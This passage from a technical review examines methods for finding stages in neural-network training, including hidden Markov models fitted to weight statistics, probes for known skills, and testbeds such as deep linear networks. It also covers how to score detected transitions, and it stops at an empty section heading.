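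The analyst still has to choose the number of states. Adding states keeps raising the likelihood, as hmmlearn's *Using AIC and BIC for Model Selection* illustrates, so analysts again need a penalty and usually choose the number with the lowest BIC:

BIC = −2 × ln(likelihood) + p × ln(n)

Here p is the number of free parameters and n is the number of checkpoints.

### Why data run short

With 14 metrics and five states, p is already large:

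| Part of the model | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first state | 4 |
| Transition matrix | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Means | 5 × 14 = 70 |
| Covariances | 5 × (14 × 15)/2 = 525 |
| Total | 619 |

A public Pythia run has 154 checkpoints, or about 31 per state, but each state has 119 means and covariances to estimate. A state with 14 or fewer checkpoints has no usable covariance matrix, because its points don't vary in every direction. Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble each other, so they provide less information than independent samples would. Ignoring the correlations between metrics would reduce the model's total to 164 parameters, but many weight metrics are strongly correlated.

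Pooling runs from different seeds provides more data, but differences between the runs can hide changes within them. *Data and model considerations for estimating time-varying functional connectivity in fMRI* (Ahrends, Stevner and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem in brain scans. When there were too few observations per parameter, the HMMs tended to assign a person's whole scan to one state. In simulations, large differences between people had the same effect.

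### Training maps and detour states

In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) fitted Gaussian HMMs to 14 metrics computed from the saved weights alone. Nine describe how the weights are spread out: the L1 norm (the sum of the weights' absolute values), the L2 norm, the ratio of the two, and the mean, median and variance of the weights and of the biases (the constants that layers add to their outputs). The other five describe how layers transform their inputs: the trace of the weight matrices, their largest singular value, the ratio of these two, and the mean and variance of all the singular values.

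Within each run, they subtracted each metric's mean and divided by its standard deviation, using at most the first 1,000 checkpoints. This puts the metrics and runs on a common scale but hides how much each metric changed. A norm that grows by 0.1% during training can look the same as one that doubles. They then set aside 20% of the runs and chose the number of states by BIC.

They draw each fitted model as a training map, with a circle for every state and an arrow for every move that at least one run made. They label each arrow with the three metrics that most influence the new state's probability, along with the difference between the two states' means. To rank the metrics, they calculate how sensitive the logarithm of that probability is to a small change in each metric. In the example with states A and B, this sensitivity is the probability of A times the difference between the means.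 After the second reading it is 0.48 × 2, or 0.96, and it approaches 0 as B becomes certain. The ranking may be partly arbitrary when two metrics are nearly the same. For example, if the weights average about zero, their variance and their L2 norm contain almost the same information.

To find out which states are associated with slow learning, Hu and colleagues calculated the share of each run's checkpoints that fell in each state. They used these shares in a linear regression to predict convergence time, the first step at which validation accuracy passes a threshold. A detour state is one that some runs skip and whose regression coefficient is positive.

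The sign of a coefficient is less informative than this definition suggests. Because the shares always add up to 1, adding 1 to every coefficient and subtracting 1 from the constant term leaves the predictions unchanged, so only differences between coefficients have a fixed meaning. Also, a run that converges late will usually spend a larger share of its checkpoints in the states before convergence, so the regression can fit very well even if the detour state didn't cause the delay.

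### Forty seeds per task

Hu and colleagues trained 40 networks on each task. In the table, R² is the share of variation in convergence time that the regression accounts for.

| Task | States | Map | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 6 | forks | 0.977 |
| Modular addition, stabilised | 3 | single path | 0.514 |
| Sparse parity | 6 | forks | 0.961 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | single path | 0.094 |
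| CIFAR-100, destabilised | 5 | forks | 0.905 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 6 | single path | 0.049 |

The modular-addition experiment repeats Nanda and colleagues' setup with sums modulo 113. All runs start in state 1, where they memorise the training data, and reach a low loss in state 3, but some take thousands of epochs longer than others. The fastest of three example runs goes directly from state 1 to state 3, where the L2 norm is 1.68 standard deviations lower than in state 1. A slower run goes through state 2, where the norm is only 0.59 standard deviations lower. The slowest goes first to state 5, where the norm is 2.08 standard deviations lower than in state 1, then to state 2 and then to state 3.

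Hu and colleagues conclude that the fastest runs have a "just-right" drop in the norm. But the size of the first drop may not be what matters, because by their state means the slowest path also includes a rebound of about 1.5 standard deviations between states 5 and 2. Each run also has its own scale, so a larger standardised drop isn't necessarily a larger drop in the norm itself. States 2 and 5 qualify as detours, with coefficients of 1.19 and 0.95, compared with −0.20 for state 3. State 1 has a coefficient of 0.98 although every run visits it, which would be expected if runs that converge late simply spend more time in the early states.

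In the sparse-parity task, a network receives 40 bits and must learn which three determine the answer. Fast runs go straight from state 2 to state 5 while the L2 norm falls, but slow runs first pass through state 0, where the norm is higher.

All 40 training runs of ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-100 went through the same five states in the same order, and the L1 and L2 norms rose at every change of state. The networks trained on MNIST also all followed a single path through their states.

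The forks depend on the training setup as well as the task. ResNet18 normally has batch normalisation and residual connections, which let signals bypass layers. When Hu and colleagues removed both, the map for CIFAR-100 forked at the first state. Of the 40 runs, 29 took the fast branch and converged in 3,530 steps on average, while 12 took the slow branch and converged in 7,260. The counts total 41 because a run can go back and take the other branch.

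They also stabilised training on modular addition by adding layer normalisation and reducing the batch size from 2,048 to 256. The networks then learned about 30 times faster, and all followed the same path, with memorisation in the first state and generalisation in the last. If the speed-up is measured in epochs, part of it comes from the smaller batches, which give 15 weight updates per epoch instead of two. They made both changes at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

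In one case, the map separated five BERT models with different seeds into a group of two and a group of three, although their losses decreased at about the same rate. The groups differed in whether their average weight first rose or fell. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the two groups behave differently. The dataset is also very small. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports only 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of the five runs, or 140 in total.

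### Fifty language-model runs

Van der Wal and colleagues applied the same method to Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each. They used five states for every size so that they could compare them, and report that five was close to the best number by BIC in each case. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) also arrives at five states for a single HMM shared by runs with different data orders.

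They describe standardising each statistic across seeds at each checkpoint. Taken literally, this would remove any average trend the seeds share and make it hard to find boundaries common to all of them. They probably pooled the checkpoints as well.

Of the 50 runs, 48 passed through the five states in order. The table gives the average step of each change of state, leaving out the other two runs:

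| Model size | First change | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| 31M | 7,000 | 42,000 | 69,000 | 104,000 |
| 70M | 6,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 94,000 |
| 160M | 2,000 | 18,000 | 61,000 | 100,000 |
| 410M | 18,000 | 35,000 | 73,000 | 114,000 |

For the four smaller model sizes, the standard deviation across seeds was at most 3,500 steps. For the 410M models, it was over 20,000 steps for the first three changes, even without the two unusual runs. The paper's text places the second and third changes between steps 1,000 and 10,000, which doesn't match these figures.

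The maps show little detail about early training, when other studies found the largest changes in Pythia's representations and outputs. Only 11 of the 154 checkpoints come before step 1,000. Ten seeds provide 110 of these early checkpoints, but a separate state for them would add more than 120 parameters.

The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model. Both entered state 2 early and never reached state 3. Instead, they moved to state 4, as the largest singular value and the variance of the singular values rose, and then back to state 0. Accuracy fell sharply during the later moves, but Van der Wal and colleagues point out that the two runs had left the usual path long before that. Both runs also had spikes in their training loss, so an analyst could have identified them without an HMM.

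For the 410M models, the number of checkpoints in each state predicted final accuracy with an R² of 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with ten runs and five counts that add up to a fixed total, random data would give an R² of about 0.44 on average. The regression also mostly separates the two unusual runs from the other eight. The paper lists a "coefficient" for each seed, but the ten values add up to zero, as predicted standardised scores would. The values are −0.57 and −2.80 for the unusual seeds and between 0.29 and 0.49 for the others.

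HMMs fitted to the 31M, 70M and 160M models also separated these two runs when applied to the 410M checkpoints, with R² values of 0.96 to 0.97, but the HMM fitted to the 14M models did not, with an R² of 0.18. Reliable predictions needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which is too late to save much computation by stopping a bad run.

### Telling steps from a slope

An HMM always represents a run as a series of states, so it cuts a steady drift into pieces, as a changepoint search with flat segments does. If a metric rises in a straight line with very little noise, a rough calculation suggests that selecting the number of states by BIC would give about a dozen for ten runs of 154 checkpoints, even though the line has no stages. If 14 metrics rise together, it would give only about three, because each extra state then adds more than 120 parameters, which BIC penalizes.

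Hu and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. For CIFAR-100, where the L2 norm rises throughout, an HMM fitted only to the norm used ten states, while one fitted to all 14 metrics used five. Across the six setups, the norm alone gave between 5 and 15 states, and the full set gave between 3 and 6. The number of states depends on how many parameters each state adds, so an analyst shouldn't read it as the number of stages. The transitions between states in the CIFAR-100 map are also much alike, as one would expect if the HMM had divided a smooth drift into pieces.

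Pohle and colleagues tested this weakness on simulated data with two true states. When the data met the model's assumptions, BIC chose two states in all 100 simulations. When the mean wandered slowly within each state, it chose three in 95 of 100. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which has a smaller penalty, always chose four or five. The integrated completed likelihood chose two every time because it penalises overlap between states. But if a training metric drifts with little noise, neighbouring sections of the drift also overlap little, so this criterion probably wouldn't solve the problem for training metrics. Li and Bolker (2017) also found, in a study of panthers' movements, that leaving out a source of variation over time can produce too many states.

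To check whether a run moves in steps or drifts, the analyst can first plot the metrics within each state. If the run moves in steps, the readings should scatter around the state's mean without a trend. If it drifts, they will start on one side of the mean and end on the other. The analyst can also refit the model with one more state. Boundaries at real steps should mostly stay where they are. On a steady slope they all move, for example from 25%, 50% and 75% of the run with four states to 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% with five.

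The time spent in each state, called the dwell time, can also help distinguish a steady drift from distinct stages. A steady drift gives states of about equal length, while distinct stages have no particular reason to be equally long. In the 14M Pythia models, the four states after the first boundary last about 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps, which looks more like a drift. The evidence for a steady drift is weaker in the 160M models, where the corresponding states last about 16,000, 43,000, 39,000 and 43,000 steps. But a drift that speeds up or slows down would also give unequal dwell times.

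These dwell times also conflict with the HMM's assumption that the chance of leaving a state is the same at every checkpoint. Under that assumption, dwell times that average 33 checkpoints have a standard deviation of about 32. In the 14M models, the boundaries vary by only 1 to 4 checkpoints between seeds. In another of Pohle and colleagues' simulations, BIC selected three states instead of two every time because the dwell times were too regular for the model.

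A more direct test is to fit a model of continuous drift to the same runs and compare the two models' likelihoods on runs left out of both fits. Suppose a metric goes from 0 to 1 with a noise standard deviation of 0.01. If it rises in a straight line, a line fits better than a five-state HMM by about 1.8 nats per checkpoint. If it climbs five equal steps, the HMM fits better by about the same amount, apart from a small penalty for switching states. Leaving out whole runs is important because a missing checkpoint is easy to guess from its neighbours.

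Real data may not give such a clear answer. Neuroscientists have a similar problem when deciding whether a neural signal ramps up gradually or jumps at a different time in each trial, because both look like a ramp when the trials are averaged. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* reports that a ramp was the best fit for about half of the single trials, and a step was the best fit for the rest.

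An autoregressive HMM, which Hu and colleagues suggest for future work, gives each state a rule for predicting the next reading from the previous one. A single state can then describe a steady drift, and a new state is needed only when the rule changes. But this would add parameters to a model that already has too little data, and it might not help with steps that are close together. *Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures* finds that ordinary HMMs recover overlapping transitions less well, even from validation accuracy.

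Agreement across seeds is weaker evidence than it seems, because seeds that share a smooth drift will also share its artificial boundaries. Forks are more informative because they show that runs took different routes through the metrics, although each route could still be smooth. To test a boundary on a single path, the analyst can compare runs that train at different speeds. If the boundary marks a real change in what the model has learned, it should move with a separate measure of that change, even when the metrics reach the same values earlier or later.

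## How do these methods compare with probes for a known skill?

To measure a known skill separately from these methods, analysts usually use a probe and date the skill by the rise in the probe's score. Some probes test behaviour, some look for information in the activations, and some measure how far a known circuit has formed. Different kinds of probe can date the same skill thousands of steps apart.

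### Three kinds of probe

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, wrote 91 short behavioural tests, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running", or translating a word and then reversing it, and ran them on checkpoints from four families of language models. They dated each skill by the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeded a threshold. Copying came first and multi-step arithmetic came late. But the checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, so all the skills a model learned before its first checkpoint share a date. This spacing is too wide to show when induction heads form, which is typically well before 20 billion tokens.

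A model can also hold information that it doesn't use in its answers. An analyst can look for it by freezing each checkpoint, training a simple classifier to predict a label from the activations, and scoring the classifier on new examples. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, did this with OLMo 3 32B. They gave the model nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations on one, and asked it which one they had disturbed. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the classifier found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. In the finished base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. An analyst using the classifier would therefore date the ability near the start of training, much earlier than the model's answers would suggest.

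The classifier was also right 37.2% of the time before the model had any training, compared with 11.3% when the labels were shuffled. A good score can therefore reflect what the classifier has learned rather than what the model has. Measuring selectivity, the classifier's margin over a control task with arbitrary labels, helps guard against this. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) finds that in OLMo-2-7B, classifiers recovered a word's dictionary form less accurately late in training than early on, but selectivity kept rising. The drop in accuracy suggests that the model was losing this information, but the rise in selectivity suggests that it was encoding it more distinctly.

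Another safeguard is a baseline model. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on spoken Dutch with one trained on non-speech sounds. Most of the Dutch models' scores for linguistic structure rose from the start of training but didn't exceed the baseline's until about step 10,000. The score for parts of speech exceeded it at about step 25,000, and the score for sentence structure at about step 50,000. Before those points, the models may just have been learning about sound.

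Progress measures require more knowledge, because the analyst builds them from a circuit that somebody has already worked out. Nanda and colleagues found that their network adds using waves at five key frequencies. They split the network's output scores into waves, deleted some of them and measured the loss again:

- Restricted loss keeps only the key frequencies and a constant term. It falls as the general algorithm improves.
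- Excluded loss removes only the key frequencies, and uses the training data. It rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm for examples it had memorised.

Excluded loss began to rise at about epoch 1,400, whereas a behavioural test would have dated addition to about epoch 10,000.

Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which frequencies to keep. Barez and colleagues say that researchers typically work out a mechanism at the end of training and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. Such a measure could miss a structure that formed and later disappeared. Nanda and colleagues also say that the analysis took a lot of manual effort and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

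### A circuit with two parts

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, used seven circuit measures to follow two skills that a network has to combine. Their two-layer transformer reads assignments such as c = 1 and b = 17, then solves sums such as b + 19 modulo 59. One measure tests whether the part of the network that adds gives correct answers when it receives pairs of numbers directly. Others test whether attention links each variable to its number and passes the right numbers on to be added.

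The measures divide training into three phases. In the first, which lasted about 5,000 steps, the network learned to add plain numbers, and the links between variables and numbers began to form. In the second, it learned to look up variables, and accuracy on most problems containing them jumped between steps 5,300 and 5,400. The routing measures then levelled off at 80–99%, because the network still failed when the variable b was in a position held out of the training data. In the third, between steps 14,500 and 16,000, it began to handle those cases too.

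Accuracy on separate groups of problems shows both jumps without any circuit measures, but the circuit measures help explain them. For example, at the first jump, the token that produces the answer began attending to variables as well as plain numbers. A second training run had the same two jumps at different times, but the difficult variable was k, so a probe built around b would have missed the second jump.

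### Changepoints in grammar scores

An analyst can also apply a changepoint method to a probe's score. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* does this for a language model trained on 100 million words. The paper tests the model on 67 classes of grammatical contrast, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The score is the gap between the two sentences in log perplexity, which is the average loss per token. The paper dates the change in each gap using both CUSUM and ruptures, a software package for changepoint detection.

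| Preference for the grammatical sentence | Classes | Average CUSUM date | Average ruptures date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right early and late | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Wrong early, right late | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

The two methods often give different dates for the same curve. For one class of questions, CUSUM gives step 350 and ruptures gives step 9,750. Both sets of dates also cluster oddly. All 67 ruptures dates fall on five checkpoints, possibly because the package by default tests only every fifth reading as a candidate boundary. The CUSUM dates cluster near the start and end of the run, with 18 at step 350 and 19 at step 20,000 or later.

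Some of the early dates may be real, but the paper's version of CUSUM is also biased towards dates near the start or end of the series. It compares the average gap before and after each possible cut, without allowing for the number of readings on each side. With 100 readings of pure noise, the difference between the two averages is typically about 3.6 times as large for a cut after the second reading as for a cut in the middle. The paper concludes that grammar takes shape at around steps 5,000 to 7,000, but only two of the 67 CUSUM dates are in that range.

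The paper makes CUSUM its main method because CUSUM separates the three groups more clearly. That choice came after the results, and the groups aren't independent of the dates, because the paper defines the groups by the sign of the same gap early and late in training. A changepoint also doesn't show that the model learned the rule. In 23 of the 67 classes, the model preferred the ungrammatical sentences both early in training and at the end.

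### Thresholds and scores

Simple thresholds have problems too. Liu and colleagues tested whether different models learn the tasks in the same order, using four dating rules and 36 pairs of models:

| A task emerges when accuracy reaches | Average rank correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80%, for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 50% of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
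| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

The order is consistent for fixed thresholds but much less so for relative ones. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because relative thresholds depend on each model's best score. If one model ends at 90% accuracy on a task and another at 10%, half the best score is 45% for the first and 5% for the second. Howe stopped using relative thresholds after an outlier late in one Pythia run distorted the dates. They are still common in studies of word learning. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), for example, counts a word as learned when its loss is halfway between chance and the lowest value the model reaches.

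But the fixed thresholds also have an advantage unrelated to the order in which models learn tasks. Liu and colleagues put all the tasks that a model never learns in a tie for last place. If two models fail the same 50 tasks out of 100 and learn the other 50 in unrelated orders, the rank correlation is still about 0.86. Part of the agreement may therefore reflect which tasks are too hard. Repeating the comparison with only the tasks that both models learned would show how much.

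The estimated date of a skill also depends on the score used. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained transformers of six sizes on eight simple tasks. The log-probability of the right answer passed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%. If a probability rises from 1% to 100%, the midpoint of its logarithm is at 10%, when a wrong answer can easily be more likely. Billa therefore dates skills by accuracy, which must stay above 50% for three checkpoints. Requiring several checkpoints helps with noisy scores, but some abilities may have no single date. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) finds some that switch back and forth during training, even when the score is a probability.

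### What each approach misses

A probe shows what changed, but somebody has to first choose which skill to measure. Arnold and colleagues compare that choice to a physicist's search for an order parameter, a quantity that distinguishes the phases of a material. Finding one takes intuition and prior understanding.

A skill-agnostic signal doesn't require choosing a skill to probe, but the analyst then has to work out what the signal means. Billa's results show how difficult this can be. For each task, Billa measured RankMe, the effective rank of the model's activations, which dropped sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. On the hard tasks, such as multiplication, the low point always came before the model learned the task, and Billa concludes that RankMe is a reliable precursor.

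However, the drop in RankMe came at about the same time for every task and model size, while the models learned the tasks anywhere between step 100 and step 56,000. Any event in the first 1,000 steps will come before a skill learned at step 5,000. RankMe apparently also dropped for the hardest multiplication problems in the smallest model, which never learned them. The size of the lead also depends on the probe. The smallest model reached 50% accuracy on medium-difficulty modular arithmetic at step 6,500. A log-probability probe that detected the skill 3 to 15 times earlier would date it to between about steps 430 and 2,170, which overlaps with the drop. Billa acknowledges that RankMe can detect a reorganisation but can't identify the circuit behind it.

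### Matching metrics to boundaries afterwards

After finding a boundary, an analyst may search through many metrics for one that changes at the same time. Suppose 20 metrics are unrelated to the boundary, and each changes once, at a random point in the run. If a match is a change within 5% of the run's length on either side of the boundary, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. With four well-separated boundaries, the chance that every one has a match is 58%.

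The risk is probably higher in practice, because many metrics change early in training, when boundaries are also common, and because the analyst can try different thresholds, layers and dating methods. Rubin and colleagues say they chose their main setting after looking at a wider range of results. The finished model's accuracy was 89.6% when they disturbed the activations at layer 0, but 37.7% when they did so at layer 6. Interpreting LLC stages carries a similar risk.

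To avoid this, the analyst can fix the metrics, the dating rule and the window width in advance, or choose them on some seeds and test them on others. Howe did both for induction heads, in 30 small transformers that differed only in their seed. From 15 of the runs, Howe estimated the delay between the appearance of a previous-token head and the start of induction, with a margin of about 150 steps on either side. The prediction was correct in all 15 other runs. With the rule unchanged, it was also correct in 10 of 10 runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language.

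Howe also designed a test to make the rule fail, using models that couldn't learn induction and a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons. Previous-token heads formed in all ten runs, so the rule gave ten false alarms. Even if two changes reliably coincide in one setting, one can therefore occur without the other in a different setting.

Held-out seeds are a weak test if every run changes at about the same step. In Howe's 30 runs, the latest induction date was 1.31 times the earliest. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also finds little variation across three seeds. In such cases, changing the batch size or learning rate is a stricter test because it changes the dates. Held-out seeds are more useful for the abilities in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026),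 which emerge abruptly and at random in Pythia models.

### Using both

An analyst who has several runs can combine the two approaches:

1. Set some seeds aside. Choose a few probes and write down a dating rule for each, preferably a fixed threshold that the score must stay above for several checkpoints.
2. Run the skill-agnostic methods on the other seeds and list the boundaries before looking at any probe scores.
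3. Date the probes on the same runs. Note any boundary that no probe explains, and any rise in a probe's score that has no boundary nearby.
4. For each unexplained boundary, compare the checkpoints on either side. Look at the examples whose losses changed most and the components whose activations changed most, guess what the model learned, and build a new probe to test the guess.
5. Run the new probe on the seeds set aside, without changing the rule, and count how often it matches the boundary. Then move the boundaries to random steps and count again, to see how many matches chance would produce.
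6. If the probe points to a particular circuit, train a model in which that circuit can't form, much as Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention structure in BERT. If the boundary is still there, something else caused it.

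## How well do the methods recover transitions of known timing?

Testing a detector requires training runs whose transitions have been dated by some other means. Few collections of checkpoints meet this requirement. The addition task used to test POLCA has exact skill labels but no record of when the model learned each skill. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (Schürholt, Meynent et al., 2025) provides about 2,500 networks with more than 60,000 checkpoints, but its phases are regions of the training settings, defined by how noisy training is and how much data there is for the size of the model. An analyst can use its labels to identify a network's phase but not to date changes during a run.

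### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by two or more weight matrices successively, with no nonlinear step between them. A single matrix could compute the same function, but training several together produces plateaus and sudden drops in the loss, and theory predicts when they occur. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, split the task into modes, each linking one input pattern to one output pattern. The modes come from the singular value decomposition of the input-output correlations, and a mode's singular value s is its strength.

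Let a be how much of a mode the network has learned, starting at a small value a₀ and ending at s. With two matrices, uncorrelated inputs and a small learning rate,

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where the unit of time is 1 divided by the learning rate. Learning is slow at first because a is small, and slow at the end because s − a is small, so the curve is S-shaped. The network has learned half of the mode at

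t = ln(s/a₀ − 1) / (2s)

For s = 4 and a₀ = 0.01, this is ln(399)/8, or about 0.75. With a learning rate of 0.001, one unit is 1,000 steps, so the date is about step 750. The table also gives the time each mode takes to go from 10% to 90% learned:

| Strength | Half learned, a₀ = 0.01 | 10% to 90% | Half learned, a₀ = 0.000001 | 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.47–1.02 | 1.90 | 1.63–2.17 |
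| 2 | 1.32 | 0.77–1.87 | 3.63 | 3.08–4.18 |
| 1 | 2.30 | 1.20–3.40 | 6.91 | 5.81–8.01 |

With a₀ = 0.01, the transitions overlap, because the second mode is 10% learned before the first is 90% learned. Starting from smaller weights lengthens the delays before the transitions but not the transitions, so they are well separated in the right-hand columns. An experimenter can set the amount of overlap by choosing a₀. The general theory has the same pattern, with the network moving between saddles, which are points where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. According to *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026), the network stays near each saddle for a time that grows with the logarithm of 1 over the initial weight size, then moves to the next in a time that doesn't depend on the initial size. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot,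 Ged and colleagues, 2021) shows that a wide network with large initial weights starts far from any saddle, so it may have no stages to find.

The waits also depend on depth. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) summarises earlier results in which the first wait grows logarithmically as the initial weights shrink in a network with two matrices, but as a power law in one with more. By Saxe and colleagues' equations, reducing a₀ from 0.01 to 0.000001 triples the half-learning time of a mode of strength 1 with two matrices. With three matrices, the time increases about 26-fold, from about 3.8 to 99.

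A network with a single matrix is a good control. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) shows that such a network approaches each mode exponentially, without stage-like transitions. Starting from zero, it has learned half of every mode at time 0.69, whatever the mode's strength. An analyst could train both networks on the same data and count any boundary detected in the single-matrix run as a false alarm.

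Even when the theory is exact, the date of a transition depends on how the transition is defined. A mode of strength s and learned strength a contributes (s − a)² to the squared error, and this term falls fastest when a is s/3. If the transition is dated to when a reaches s/2, a detector that perfectly marked the steepest fall in each mode's error would be early. At a learning rate of 0.001, it would be 87 steps early for the mode of strength 4 and 347 steps early for the mode of strength 1. The weaker modes are also hard to see in the total loss. The modes of strengths 4, 2 and 1 contribute to its drop in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1, so the last transition accounts for less than 5% of the whole drop.

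The formula assumes that the modes start out separate and don't interact. Saxe and colleagues compared it with simulations of a linear and a nonlinear network, both started from small random weights. They found it a reasonable approximation for both, although competition between modes caused delays, as did the nonlinearity. They warned that the match for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task. Training on small batches adds another source of error. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes the noise-free dynamics as well understood, but the behavior of small-batch training in the staged regime as an open problem. An analyst can avoid relying on the formula by multiplying the weight matrices together at each checkpoint and measuring how much of each mode the product contains.

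### The toy model of superposition

For this second testbed, theory gives the plateaus but not the dates. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a network that compresses six features into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Only one feature is active in each input, with a value between 0 and 1. The network assigns each feature an arrow in a plane, and the researchers proved that several regular polygons of arrows are critical points, where the gradient is zero. They also calculated exact losses and LLCs:

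| Arrangement | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, with the sixth output always 0 | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon, with the sixth output fixed at its average, 1/12 | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

In training, the loss stayed on plateaus at the calculated values. Some runs went from a square to the first pentagon and then to the second. An analyst can date a transition by when the loss leaves one known level and reaches the next, and confirm it by checking the arrows. With an ordinary loss curve, the analyst would have to guess how many plateaus there were.

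The estimated LLC rose as the loss dropped, so it marked these transitions. For the most degenerate critical points the estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC, but they were still in the correct order. The second pentagon and the hexagon have exactly the same true LLC, although the hexagon's loss is 22% lower, so even a perfect LLC estimator would show no lasting change if a run moved directly from one to the other.

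Theory can't supply the list of true transitions here either. Bayesian inference moves from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 examples, close to the predicted 600, but Chen, Lau and colleagues did not observe this move in gradient-based training. Scoring a detector against the Bayesian prediction would therefore penalize it for not reporting a transition that didn't happen. In one set of experiments, they started the runs near a square to make each more likely to pass through several plateaus. Such runs are useful for measuring how many transitions a detector finds, but of little use for measuring false alarms.

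### Testbeds dated by accuracy

Modular addition and sparse parity are closer to ordinary training, because a nonlinear network has to learn a rule. Researchers usually date the transition by held-out accuracy, as Hu and colleagues did for their convergence times. In sparse parity, a network that hasn't learned to use the three relevant bits can do no better than chance on new inputs.

Held-out accuracy provides a date for the transition that is independent of a detector using only weights or training losses. The date is less independent of a detector that uses the model's outputs on the same held-out examples, because accuracy and the detector's signal will tend to change together.

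A single date based on accuracy also misses changes inside the network. In Nanda and colleagues' run, the general algorithm began to form at epoch 1,400. A detector that correctly marked this change would be scored as raising a false alarm unless the list of true times included dates from progress measures.

Conversely, a measure can change with no clear link to the known time of a transition. In a discussion of *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a write-up of a hackathon project, one participant could not tell from the learning coefficient when the model began to generalise. The test loss turned sharply downwards after the first five checkpoints. The learning coefficient started to rise faster, but the participant thought the falling training loss could explain this.

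Some newer testbeds use artificial data with a richer structure. Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025), in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, train a small transformer on tasks with known hidden rules. Separate versions test whether it can infer missing rules, combine simple ones and break down complex ones. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers*, generate English-like sentences with a label for each word's part of speech and its role in the event. Their classifiers scored at or near chance on untrained networks, so later gains are unlikely to come from the classifier alone. But Aljaafari et al. identify the transition from joint changes in curvature, intrinsic dimension and classifier scores, so an analyst testing curvature or dimension as a detector on this data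 would need to date the transitions from classifier scores or accuracy alone.

### Scoring the detections

The analyst also needs a rule for when a detection is close enough to a true transition to count. A common rule is to match a detection to a transition if it falls within a tolerance window around the true time, using each detection and each transition in at most one match. Precision is the share of detections that have a match, and recall is the share of true transitions that have one.

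Suppose the true transitions are at steps 1,000, 3,000 and 3,400, and the detector gives 1,050, 3,200 and 6,000. With a tolerance of 100 steps, only 1,050 matches a true transition, so precision and recall are both 1/3. With a tolerance of 250, 3,200 also matches, and both rise to 2/3. Step 3,200 is within 250 steps of both 3,000 and 3,400, but each detection can match only one true transition. Without that restriction, recall would be 1 even though the detector found only one boundary where there were two.

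Precision and recall should be reported together. In a 10,000-step run with three transitions, a program that marked every 500th step would find all three within a tolerance of 250 steps, but only 3 of its 20 detections would match a transition, a precision of 15%.

Wide tolerances also make chance matches more likely. With a tolerance of 250 steps on either side, the windows around the true times cover 14% of the run, so three detections placed at random have a 36% chance of at least one match. With a tolerance of 1,000 steps, the windows cover 44% and the chance is 82%. Reporting the score for random detections next to the detector's own shows how much of the detector's score could be due to chance.

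The tolerance should be at least as large as the gap between checkpoints and should reflect how long the transitions last. In the linear example with a₀ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, the strongest mode goes from 10% to 90% in about 550 steps, while the weakest takes about 2,200. A tolerance of 250 steps is nearly half of the first transition but about a ninth of the second. Setting the tolerance as a share of each transition's length would treat them more evenly.

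The average signed timing error is also worth reporting. A detector that is always 150 steps late scores zero with a tolerance of 100 steps, even though subtracting 150 steps from each estimate would remove the error.

### A comparison of 53 measures

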